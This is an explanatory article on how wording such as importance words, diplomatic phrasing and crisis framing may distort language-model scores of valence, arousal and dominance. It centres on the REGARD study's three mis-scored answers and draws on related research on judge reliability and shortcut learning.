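# How importance words, diplomatic phrasing and crisis framing distort language-model scores of emotion in text

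## How language models score the emotion in a text

An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score or compare texts. Researchers usually use LLM judges to grade chatbot answers, but they also use them to score emotion, by rating how favourably a text portrays a person or a country, how heated the portrayal is, and how powerful its subject appears. These scores are useful only if they depend on what a text conveys, and some kinds of wording may distort them. *REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026), a study of how 19 language models describe people, places and events of the post-Soviet region, attributed three large errors by its judges to wording.

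### From a prompt to a number

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical scoring prompt. The model must rate a text on three scales: unpleasant to pleasant, calm to excited, and submissive to dominant. Each scale runs from 1.0 to 5.0, with 3.0 as neutral. The model must reply with only three numbers in JSON, a format that a program can read, such as the prompt's sample scores of 3.2, 2.5 and 3.8. A script then collects the scores for every text so that they can be analysed like any other data.

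A prompt this short doesn't define what a 4 means, so researchers add a rubric that describes what earns each score. In REGARD the scales run from 0 to 1, and the rubric describes the bottom, middle and top of each. A portrayal that condemns its subject gets a valence near 0, a neutral or clearly mixed one gets 0.5, and an admiring one gets 1. The judge may return any value in between. Chetvergov and colleagues call the whole fixed prompt a "judge contract". It also requires the judge to warn about quality problems, such as a generic answer.

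A language model produces a score the same way it produces any other text, by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When the next token should be a score, the probabilities are spread over several scores. On a scale of 1 to 9, for example, a model might assign 50% to 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 8. Most researchers take the most likely token, which gives 6. The alternative is the average weighted by probability, which gives 6.7. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on pairs of answers that people had ranked, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When they had the model explain its reasoning before scoring, the probabilities clustered around one number, and accuracy often fell.

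The choice between the average and the most likely score matters when looking for small effects of wording. A phrase that moves some probability from 6 to 7 always raises the average, but it changes the most likely score only if 7 overtakes 6, and then by a full point.

All of this describes pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one text alone. In pairwise judging, it receives two texts and picks the better one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats the pairwise verdict (A, B or tie) and the pointwise score (1 to 10) as separate measurements, and describes cases where the verdict looks decisive although the two texts' scores hardly differ. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on which text comes first, so Wang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

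Irrelevant features can sway pairwise comparisons more easily than separate (pointwise) scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers features that judges tend to like. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for pointwise scores. REGARD-style emotion scoring is pointwise, so the 9% figure is more relevant, but it is only a rough guide because the study tested judgments of quality, not emotion.

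### Valence, arousal and dominance

Psychologists have long described emotion with three scales, which researchers abbreviate to VAD. Valence is how positive or negative something appears, arousal is how emotionally intense it is, and dominance is how powerful or in control it appears. Take the sentence "After three weeks of phone calls, Maria finally got the landlord to fix the heating." On scales from 0 to 1, a reasonable scoring of Maria might be:

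- valence 0.7, because the sentence is mildly on her side;
- arousal 0.4, because there is some exasperation in "finally" but nobody is shouting;
- dominance 0.8, because she made the landlord act.

If Maria were still waiting for the repair, her dominance score would drop to perhaps 0.2, while the other two scores would move less. The landlord in the same sentence would get a lower valence score than Maria. A scorer therefore needs to know whose portrayal to score, and REGARD's judges score the portrayal of a named target. Inoshita and colleagues instead prompt for how the text makes a reader feel. The two methods can give the same text different scores without either being wrong.

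*VIBE* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026), a second study by largely the same team as REGARD, shows why one scale is not enough. Judges scored what six models wrote about 2,613 targets. Texts about the Khmer Rouge, the regime that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, and texts about the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, both scored near zero on valence but at opposite ends of the dominance scale. The Rohingya scored 0.93 out of 1 on a simple favourability scale, so the low valence of the texts about them evidently reflects suffering rather than disapproval.

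Arousal can distinguish texts that have similar valence. For example, REGARD includes two answers about the 1988 earthquake in Spitak, Armenia. The answer from YandexGPT, a Russian model, described the earthquake as one of the most destructive events in the country's history, then discussed building safety and the lessons of the past. The answer from Google's Gemma-4-26B described a colossal catastrophe, suffering that nobody could overstate, and a wound in the memory of generations.

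| Answer about the Spitak earthquake | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

A program that sorts texts into positive, neutral and negative would put both answers in the same category. But one is a sober notice and the other a lament, and this difference in tone presumably explains most of the 0.35 gap between their arousal scores.

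Before LLM judges, the easy way to score the emotion in a text was to use a word list. The NRC-VAD lexicon, which *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses as its human benchmark, contains ratings for 44,728 English words, and a program can average the ratings of the words in a text. Chetvergov and colleagues tried this for VIBE but rejected it as their main method, partly because an average over words can't show what the emotion is directed at. Arousal is also hard to score this way because it depends heavily on the situation, so nobody can judge how heated the word "enormous" is without knowing what it describes.

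### Wording that can mislead a judge

A surface marker is a word or phrase that usually accompanies a quality, such as intensity, but can appear without it. Markers are often good evidence. For example, "colossal catastrophe" is a fair sign that a writer means to convey horror, and a good judge would take it into account. But markers can mislead a judge when the text lacks the quality they usually accompany.

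Three kinds of marker matter for emotion scores. An importance marker declares something significant, as "enormous contribution" does. Diplomatic phrasing is courteous, balanced wording that can cover an ambivalent or critical message. Crisis framing presents events as an emergency, a breakdown or a threat. In each of these invented pairs the reported events stay the same:

| Marker | Plain version | Version with the marker |
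|---|---|---|
| Importance marker | She published eleven papers on soil drainage. | She made an enormous contribution to her field, publishing eleven papers on soil drainage. |
| Diplomatic phrasing | The council turned down six of the club's ten requests. | The council was glad to support four of the club's ten requests and regrets that it could not take the other six forward at this stage. |
| Crisis framing | The deputy mayor took over the town hall on Monday and dismissed the council. | With the town in deep crisis, the deputy mayor took over the town hall on Monday and dismissed the council. |

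Calling the papers on drainage an enormous contribution doesn't make them more stirring, so a jump in arousal would be suspect. The club has had six requests refused in both versions, so a much higher valence for the council's view of the club would mean that the model had scored politeness as approval. The deputy mayor controls the town hall in both versions, so if the word "crisis" lowered the deputy mayor's dominance, the score would reflect the mood of the sentence rather than who was in charge.

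Two versions of a text that differ only in the marker make a paired edit. The marker effect is the mean change in a judge's score when only the marker is added. For *n* pairs it is

marker effect = (1/*n*) × Σ (score with marker − score without marker).

If a judge gives fifty plain sentences a mean arousal of 0.30 and their marked versions a mean of 0.42, the marker effect on arousal is +0.12. This difference is not necessarily an error, because "deep crisis" adds a small claim about the town as well as changing the wording, and people may adjust their ratings too. The excess marker effect therefore subtracts the change in human ratings from the change in the judge's.

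### Measuring agreement

Researchers test a judge by comparing its scores with people's. The usual standard is the human reference rating, the mean of the scores that several people gave the same text on the same scale. A judge's score is inflated if it is well above that mean and suppressed if it is well below. Four statistics summarize the comparison over many texts, and the same judge can do well on one and poorly on another.

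**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, regardless of direction. An error of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 means the judge is off by about a seventh of the scale on average.

**Pearson correlation**, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Suppose people give five texts arousal ratings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a judge gives them 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The correlation is 1, even though every score is 0.2 too high. A constant bias therefore doesn't change the correlation and shows up only in the mean absolute error. Inflation that affects only some texts usually lowers the correlation as well.

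*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of a standard set of images with those of large groups of people, and found correlations of 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. Correlations were lower for single words in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, which compared a model's internal representation of isolated words with human ratings and found correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal.

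**Spearman rank correlation** works like Pearson's but uses only the order of the scores. A judge whose scores all fall in a narrow band can still reach 1 if it puts the texts in the right order. Spearman therefore suits ranking models by how intensely they write, when the exact scores don't matter.

**Krippendorff's alpha** measures agreement among any number of raters, corrected for chance. The formula is

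α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random pairing of the ratings. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two scores. Alpha can be low even when raters give similar scores. If everybody rates nearly everything between 0.4 and 0.6, the differences are small, but random pairing would produce differences just as small.

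Correcting for chance can substantially change an agreement score. Two raters who ignore the text and each answer "yes" 90% of the time will still agree on 82% of items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human preferences. When they replaced the plain percentage of matching verdicts with Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure for two raters, every judge's score fell by 33 to 41 percentage points.

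People also disagree with each other, more on some scales than on others. For VIBE, four annotators labelled texts about each of 325 targets. The correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.798 for valence, 0.702 for dominance and 0.495 for arousal. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since the team converted 28 emotion labels into only 23 distinct points on the VAD scales. The judge's correlation with the pooled human ratings was higher on all three scales, at 0.944, 0.863 and 0.773. This does not make the judge a better rater than a person, because pooling four people's ratings cancels much of their individual noise and makes the result easier to match than one person's ratings.

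### Where such scores are used

VIBE and REGARD audit how models portray people, countries and groups, using the judge's scores as their main evidence. Social scientists use LLM judges more broadly to annotate text. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), Cheng, Lam and colleagues had one label 68,000 public chatbot prompts and another 140,000 donated by 52 volunteers. Those labels record the role a user gives the AI, such as decision-maker, rather than emotion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scores the emotional tone of its own models' output. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview defines "apparent affect" as the valence and intensity of behaviour that in a human would accompany an emotional state. The company also compared judges' scores of the model's answers with readings of emotion concepts from inside the model, and found correlations from 0.18 to 0.46, with valence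 the highest. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, transcripts from training average 4.37 out of 7 for valence and 3.97 for arousal. The valence average for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 was 4.25, a difference Anthropic calls small. If the newer model habitually used slightly warmer phrasing, and that raised the judge's score by an eighth of a point, it would be enough to produce the difference.

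## The REGARD study and its three mis-scored answers

REGARD contains the most specific version of the suspicion that wording distorts emotion scores. Chetvergov and colleagues set out to study the models' portrayals, not the judges, and found the three mis-scored answers when they checked their judges against human raters.

### The answers, the judges and the raters

The study's 500 targets fall into six categories: persons, countries, events, organisations, social groups, and cultural objects and places. Nineteen models each answered three Russian prompts per target, giving 28,500 answers. Two of the prompts were differently worded invitations to take an evaluative stance, and the third was a request for a neutral description. Four of the models come from Russian developers (YandexGPT, GigaChat, T-pro-it-2.1 and AVIBE), and the others include several versions of Mistral, Qwen and Granite.

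The main results rest on the 9,500 answers to the evaluative-stance prompt. This prompt presumably also produces more of the wording at issue here, since a model asked to evaluate a scientist or an ethnic minority will use praise or tactful phrasing more often than one asked to describe them.

Two judges scored the answers under the same judge contract, so differences between their scores can't come from different instructions. One was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) introduced as the company's most cost-efficient small model, at 15 cents per million input tokens. At 1,000 input tokens per request, feeding it all 28,500 answers would cost a little over four dollars. The other was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba Cloud released in April 2026 with weights that anyone can download. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. Both models are small, so errors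 in their scores don't show that the strongest current models would make the same ones.

Chetvergov and colleagues cite *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* to support using two judges. That study tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, so its results are not direct evidence that either REGARD judge is reliable.

A second judge can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. If both judges treat courtesy as approval, they will agree and both be wrong. Chetvergov and colleagues raise a related concern that the two judges, both from outside the region, may share assumptions about it.

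Only people can catch that kind of error. In REGARD, fifteen annotators supplied 900 ratings of 300 answers, about 1% of all the answers. Each annotator rated 60 answers on average. Each answer received three ratings, and the human reference rating is their mean.

### How well the scores agreed

| Measure | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two judges | 0.887 | 0.461 | 0.675 |
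| Correlation of judges with human means | 0.845 | 0.565 | 0.513 |
| Mean absolute error of judges against human means | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.164 |
| Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters | 0.527 | 0.284 | 0.207 |

Valence has the highest correlation with human ratings and also the largest average error. Valence scores can range from near 0 for a catastrophe to near 1 for a beloved poet, so a judge that gets this broad order right will correlate well with people even if each score is off by 0.17. Arousal scores probably vary less, since the models' average arousal scores range only from 0.34 to 0.58. When most answers are near the middle of the scale, a judge that gives everything a middling score will have a small average error and almost no correlation. The low error on arousal therefore isn't evidence that the judges are good at scoring it.

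The judges agreed with each other on dominance (0.675) more than they agreed with people (0.513). A shared mistake would produce this pattern, for example if both judges gave low dominance scores to anything that sounded like a crisis. The human ratings were also noisy, which would produce the same pattern.

The alpha values show how noisy the ratings are. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator–Krippendorff's Alpha Calculator*, give the usual thresholds from Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure. An alpha of 0.80 or more counts as reliable, values from 0.67 to 0.79 support tentative conclusions, and anything lower indicates poor agreement, either because raters apply the scheme inconsistently or because the scheme is flawed. All three REGARD values fall in the lowest band, and the value for dominance is less than a third of the 0.67 needed for tentative conclusions.

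Low agreement on arousal and dominance is common, though. *Beyond Text* (2026), a study of emotion in dialogue, reports alphas of 0.680 for valence, 0.304 for arousal and 0.271 for dominance. The three scales rank in the same order in REGARD, and its alphas for arousal and dominance are not much lower. The models in *Beyond Text* also did worst where the annotators disagreed most. GPT models scored 0.60–0.67 for valence but only 0.34–0.39 for arousal on a measure of agreement that also penalises constant offsets. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised the scores of Llama models to 0.74–0.78 for valence and 0.44–0.48 for arousal, which still left a large gap between the two. The explanation in *Beyond Text* is that noisy human ratings limit how well any model can match them.

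It is possible to estimate that ceiling for REGARD. If alpha stands for the reliability of one rating, a standard formula gives the higher reliability of the mean of *k* ratings:

reliability of mean = *k*α ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)α).

With *k* = 3, this gives 0.77 for valence, 0.54 for arousal and 0.44 for dominance. A flawless judge's scores would correlate with these means at about the square root of the means' reliability, because no judge can predict the remaining noise.

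| Scale | Reliability of a three-rating mean | Highest correlation to expect | Judges' correlation | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.845 | 96% |
| Arousal | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.565 | 77% |
| Dominance | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.513 | 77% |

By these rough figures, the judges ordered the answers on valence about as well as ratings of this quality could show. On arousal and dominance, they fell about a quarter short of the maximum, so they may have made real errors, though with less error overall than correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 suggest. Because the maximum for dominance is only about 0.66, the judges' closer agreement with each other on that scale is not evidence of a shared mistake.

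Alpha also doesn't distinguish systematic bias from random variation, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. It can be the same whether one annotator consistently gives lower arousal ratings than the rest or all of them rate inconsistently from answer to answer. This matters for single answers because each got only three ratings from the panel of 15 annotators. If two of those came from annotators who tend to rate low, the human mean would be low, and a judge that scored the answer sensibly would appear to have inflated the score.

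### Zadeh, the Uzbeks of Kazakhstan and the Tajik elections

Chetvergov and colleagues took their three examples from answers where the judge score and the human mean differed by at least 0.25. Each example concerns a different scale and, in their account, a different kind of wording.

| Target | Scale | Judge score | Human mean | Error | Multiple of the scale's average error | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
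| Lotfi Zadeh | Arousal | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 2.3 | Importance markers |
| Uzbeks in Kazakhstan | Valence | 0.90 | 0.43 | +0.47 | 2.8 | Diplomatic phrasing |
| 1992 elections in Tajikistan | Dominance | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.70 | 4.3 | Crisis framing |

Human raters found the answer about Lotfi Zadeh, the mathematician who founded fuzzy logic, calm, at 0.25, while the judge score was in the middle of the scale. Chetvergov and colleagues attribute the difference to words that declare importance. This is plausible because an encyclopedia entry can call a scientist's work fundamental, world-famous and revolutionary in a level tone, and people who have read many such entries may barely register those words as emotional.

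It is also the weakest of the three cases. The error only just reaches the threshold, and the raters may not have been unanimous. Three ratings with a mean of 0.25 add up to 0.75, so one rater could have given the same 0.50 as the judge if the other two gave, say, 0.10 and 0.15.

The judge gave the answer about Kazakhstan's Uzbek minority a valence of 0.90, while people gave it 0.43. On the rubric's scale, 0.43 is a slightly unfavourable or mixed portrayal and 0.90 is close to glowing. Chetvergov and colleagues blame diplomatic phrasing, which would mean that the judge scored courtesy towards the group as admiration. If that happens often, audits of how models portray minorities would rate polite texts with reservations as warm ones.

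But very different ratings can produce a mean of 0.43. If the three raters gave 0.40, 0.45 and 0.45, they agreed that the text was lukewarm, and the judge's score was wrong by all three readings. If they gave 0.05, 0.35 and 0.90, the mean doesn't reflect how any of them read the text, and one rater's score matched the judge's.

The largest error concerns the 1992 elections in Tajikistan. The judge gave the portrayal a dominance of 0.10, close to powerless, while the three raters gave it a mean of 0.80. Chetvergov and colleagues attribute the low score to crisis framing. A single outlying rating can't explain the gap here. Ratings can't exceed 1, so even if two raters gave the maximum, the third gave about 0.4. All three raters therefore saw the target as much more powerful than the judge did.

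It is less clear what they took the target to be. Tajikistan held presidential elections in November 1991 and November 1994. In November 1992, during the civil war, the legislature met in Khujand and elected Emomali Rahmon as its chairman, which made him head of state. He has led the country ever since. If the target means the 1992 vote, a rater could reasonably call it powerful because of its consequences or weak because the state was falling apart. If the rubric doesn't tell raters which of these to score, that alone could produce a gap of this size, and so could the crisis wording.

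### How unusual the errors are

Chetvergov and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 answers missed by 0.25 or more, but the average errors allow a rough estimate. If the errors on each scale followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 70 answers would reach that threshold on valence, 22 on arousal and 67 on dominance. The real numbers may be lower if many scores were nearly perfect and a few were far off. Still, the examples probably come from a pool of dozens.

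Under the same bell-curve assumption, about 22 of 300 answers would have an arousal error at least as large as Zadeh's, and about 7 would have a valence error at least as large as the one for the Uzbeks of Kazakhstan. Ordinary scatter would be enough to produce both. But only 0.2 answers in 300 would have a dominance error as large as 0.70, so that error probably needs its own explanation, such as crisis framing or confusion about the target.

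Picking cases by the size of the gap also makes the gaps look bigger than they are. Cases chosen for an extreme measurement usually come out less extreme when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean. *Regressive research* describes this problem in studies of unconscious mental processes. Researchers in that field often test people's awareness of a stimulus and then analyse only those who scored as unaware. Because the test is noisy, many of those people were partly aware but scored low by chance. If the test were completely random, the "unaware" group would be just as aware as everyone else, and the researchers would wrongly attribute its performance to unconscious processing.

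A judge–human gap is a noisy measurement too. The answers with the largest gaps will include many where the three raters happened to land unusually far from the judge, and three new raters would on average land closer. The reliabilities worked out above allow an approximate correction, which pulls each human mean part of the way back towards the average for its scale:

corrected mean = scale average + reliability × (human mean − scale average).

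The corrected human means and gaps below use the Qwen judge's averages for the 19 models as a stand-in (0.72 for valence, 0.44 for arousal and 0.68 for dominance).

| Target | Human mean | Corrected human mean | Original gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi Zadeh (arousal) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Uzbeks in Kazakhstan (valence) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 1992 elections in Tajikistan (dominance) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

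The Zadeh gap falls well below the threshold that qualified it as an example. The other two shrink a little but remain large. Correcting for noise in the judge's scores would shrink all three further, but noise alone seems unlikely to explain the Tajik case.

### From a large error to its cause

Even if all three errors are real, it doesn't follow that the wording caused them. Chetvergov and colleagues looked at answers that the judges had scored badly and identified a feature of each that could explain the result. That is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but almost any text has some feature that would fit. If the judge had given Zadeh too low an arousal score, one could have blamed the technical vocabulary.

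The REGARD study doesn't count how often the same markers appear in answers that the judges scored accurately. Language models use importance words constantly. Suppose 180 of the 300 answers contain one. Then even if these words had no effect on the judge, about 60% of its large errors would occur in those answers, so finding an importance word in a mis-scored answer would tell us almost nothing. The evidence that importance words raise arousal scores would be stronger if large upward errors on arousal were, say, three times as common in answers with these words as in answers without them. Three examples, each with a different marker on a different scale, can't establish such a difference in error rates.

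Even such a count would leave other explanations open, because the markers tend to appear with particular subjects. The judges' training data covered these targets. Tajikistan's civil war began in 1992 and killed as many as 100,000 people, so a judge might give low dominance to almost any text about Tajik politics in that year, with or without crisis language. Training data that presents Zadeh as a celebrated figure could likewise raise a judge's scores for a dry text about him. The concern about the judges' shared assumptions therefore applies to the three cases, because an error caused by a judge's associations with a target would look the same as one caused by the text's wording.

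To separate the two, someone would have to remove the suspect wording from each answer and score it again. If removing the crisis wording raised the dominance score for the Tajik elections from 0.10 to 0.60, the explanation in REGARD would look good. If the score rose only to 0.15, the cause would be something else. Chetvergov and colleagues did not make this comparison for any of the three answers, so their explanation of the errors is a hypothesis. I find it most convincing for the Uzbek answer, where the proposed mistake is simple and the error is large, and least convincing for Zadeh, where there may be little error to explain.

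Repeating the test with both original judges will soon become difficult, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. OpenAI recommends a newer model, gpt-6-luna, but a different judge may respond to the same words differently, so its scores couldn't show why GPT-4o mini scored the answers as it did. Anyone who has downloaded the Qwen judge's weights can keep running it.

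## The view that judges score wording in place of content

Chetvergov and colleagues' explanation of their three errors fits a broader view that LLM judges score a text's wording instead of what it conveys. In the strong form, a judge can't detect an emotion without the words that usually signal it. In a weaker form, the judge detects the content but gives the wording too much weight. Experiments on emotion have largely ruled out the strong form, at least for telling emotional texts from neutral ones. The weaker form has decent support, though little of it concerns the kinds of marker found in REGARD.

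### How a marker could replace a quality

The proposed mechanism starts with training text. A model that learns to predict phrases such as "colossal catastrophe" also learns to associate them with intensity, because the two usually occur together. Such wording is also easier to detect than the quality being scored. The word "crisis" is a token or two long and means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs, but to work out who holds power in a passage, a model must keep track of who did what to whom. When a text has the wording but lacks the quality, the model therefore bases its score on the wording.

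Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In experiments on images and simple numerical data, deep networks relied on easily extracted features more than their predictivity justified, sometimes favoring them over more predictive ones.

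Suppose importance words correctly indicate how intense a text is in 90 out of 100 texts. A model that checks only for those words gets 90 right and can improve only slightly by learning anything harder, but it gets all ten exceptions wrong. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), shortcuts became more available as their correlation with the correct label rose. If the same holds for language, a judge would rely most on the words that usually indicate intensity correctly.

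The classifiers in both studies learned from labelled examples, whereas an LLM judge learns mostly from ordinary text and then receives a rubric. The results therefore make the mechanism plausible for judges but don't show that it occurs in them.

A judge that relied on markers would give high arousal scores to flat texts full of importance words, and low scores to harrowing texts written in plain language. If the human raters were right, all three REGARD errors involve texts that have a marker but lack the quality it suggests. Most research on emotion tests the reverse case, in which a text has the quality but lacks the marker.

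### Emotions with their own vocabulary

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* provides the broadest evidence for the view. Inoshita and colleagues took 2,000 Reddit comments from *GoEmotions* (2020), a dataset in which three to five people labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. They added 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, which has human VAD ratings. Four models responded to each text 40 times, without examples or extra training, for a total of 640,000 responses. For each emotion, the team could compare the share of annotators who chose it with the share of runs in which a model chose it.

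| Emotion | Correlation between model and human labels (range over four models) |
|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.63–0.76 |
| Love | 0.51–0.66 |
| Admiration | 0.40–0.53 |
| Disapproval | 0.23–0.31 |
| Approval | 0.10–0.15 |
| Realization | 0.06–0.18 |

People usually express gratitude with some form of "thanks", whereas someone who has just realized something may write only "so that's why he left early". To test whether this difference explains the pattern, Inoshita and colleagues gave each emotion a lexical transparency score with two components:

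- **Embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or text, so that similar meanings get similar lists. The team compared the embedding of the emotion's name with the average embedding of the comments that people had given that label.
- **Lexicon coverage.** This is the share of those comments that contain at least one word listed for the emotion in the NRC Emotion Lexicon.

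They rescaled both components to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. Across the 28 categories (27 emotions plus neutral), the rank correlation between transparency and human–model agreement was 0.51. Mean agreement was 0.47 for the five most transparent categories (love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness) and 0.19 for the five least transparent (neutral, realization, approval, relief and disapproval).

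The result supports the wording view less than it first appears to. A rank correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. More importantly, most of the correlation seems to come from embedding similarity, which alone had a correlation of 0.42. Lexicon coverage, the component based on matching words, had a correlation of 0.28, which could be chance (*p* = 0.15). Embeddings capture meaning as well as wording, so a high similarity may simply mean that comments labeled "gratitude" are clearly about gratitude. Lexicon coverage may have done poorly partly because the lexicon sorts words into only eight emotions. But either way, the wording view has trouble explaining the results for approval. "Agree" is a strong sign of approval in *GoEmotions*, stronger than "scared" is of fear, yet the models matched people far better on fear.

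Human annotators show a similar pattern. In *GoEmotions*, they agreed most on emotions with distinctive words, such as gratitude ("thanks") and amusement ("lol"), and less on grief and nervousness, which have fewer such words. Some of the models' trouble with subtler emotions may therefore reflect disagreement among people.

Unpredictable human labels can't explain all of the disagreement between the models and the annotators. Inoshita and colleagues measured how far the models' spread of labels was from the annotators', on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the four models still averaged between 0.31 and 0.56. A much smaller model trained on GoEmotions averaged 0.10. Its training let it learn the annotators' habits, but its score shows that the labels for these comments were predictable.

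The models also had a bias towards criticism. GPT-5.4-mini chose disapproval 18 percentage points more often than people did, Claude Haiku 4.5 16 points more often and Llama 3.1 8B 27 points more often. Only Qwen3-8B was close to the human rate, with a difference of 2 points. The models could be relying on the word "not", which is among the words most associated with disapproval in GoEmotions but also appears in many sentences that express no disapproval. Inoshita and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The bias is also the opposite of REGARD's error on the Uzbeks of Kazakhstan, where the judge found too little criticism.

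On EmoBank, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.49–0.67 for valence but only 0.19–0.34 for arousal and dominance. Inoshita and colleagues interpret this as the same pattern, since positive and negative feelings have the most explicit vocabulary. But they did not calculate transparency scores for the three scales, and noisier human ratings of arousal and dominance could also explain the gap.

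### Criticism in neutral words

A benchmark of 51,823 Chinese texts includes a closer counterpart to diplomatic phrasing. In *Surfacing the Unsaid*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled the feeling on a text's surface separately from the feeling it implies in context. Each can be positive, neutral or negative, which gives nine combinations. The most common is "veiled negative", where neutral wording implies dissatisfaction, reluctance or indirect criticism. Another, "formulaic positive", covers scripted politeness, such as the thanks at the end of a customer-service call.

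The models tested included GPT-4o mini, which is also one of REGARD's two judges. Asked directly, it chose the right combination for 32% of texts. The best model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, did so for 49%. Always answering "veiled negative" would score about 22% if the test texts had the same mix as the whole benchmark. The task is also hard for people. Three experts who independently labelled 300 of the texts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52, about the same as REGARD's raters did on valence.

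Zheng and colleagues also examined where a GPT model disagreed with human reviewers. They took 1,500 texts that two other models had labeled differently and had GPT choose between the two labels twice, with the order reversed the second time. They counted a text as a problem if GPT's choice changed with the order or differed from the label the reviewers accepted. This happened for 458 of the veiled negatives in the sample, or 62%.

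That rate is high, but the sample contained only texts on which two models had already disagreed, so the rate for ordinary texts is presumably lower. GPT may have read some texts too literally and missed their criticism, but it may also have imagined criticism in others, and only the first mistake would support the view that it scores wording. The benchmark also deliberately includes a lot of sarcastic and hostile online writing, which is quite different from the measured prose that language models produce about ethnic minorities.

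### Emotional texts without emotion words

A judge that detects only wording should fail on an emotional text that contains no emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) ran this test on the internal activations of six models, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes that each convey one of eight emotions through the situation alone. One describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched, the coffee cold and a small urn across from a woman's seat. Another 96 texts on the same topics were neutral.

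Keeman then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Their accuracy shows what information the activations contain. Keeman measured this accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random emotional text above a random neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model (base and instruction-tuned) | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | Which of eight emotions, no emotion words |
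|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.933–0.954 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981–0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987–0.989 |

The probes separated emotional from neutral texts essentially perfectly, even in a model with about a billion parameters and from as early as the first 9–38% of the models' layers. To test whether they were detecting vivid storytelling rather than emotion, Keeman ran a probe on 24 vivid but unemotional narratives. It assigned them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes.

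Telling one emotion from another depended somewhat more on keywords. Without them, AUROC fell by 5–7% in the smallest models and by 1–2% in the larger ones. AUROC measures ranking, not the share of vignettes for which the probe's first choice was correct, which was probably lower.

Two further results suggest that keywords act as a shortcut when they are available. Probes trained on texts with emotion words did worse on the vignettes (0.81–0.94) than vignette-trained probes did on texts with emotion words (0.92–0.96). The keyword-trained probes had evidently learned to rely partly on the words, as the proposed mechanism predicts. And when Keeman disabled one attention layer in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, its accuracy at naming the emotion fell by 52.5% on texts with keywords and by 91.7% on texts without. On texts with keywords, disabling a layer cut accuracy by more than 20% for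 only one of the model's 16 attention layers, compared with 12 on texts without. The small model apparently needed much more of its network to infer an emotion from a situation than to recognize it from a word. This contrast nearly disappeared in the larger models.

Crowd workers wrote the texts with emotion words, while a psychologist wrote all the vignettes, so the two sets differ in style as well as keywords, which confounds the comparison. Also, no panel of independent raters confirmed that each vignette conveys its intended emotion.

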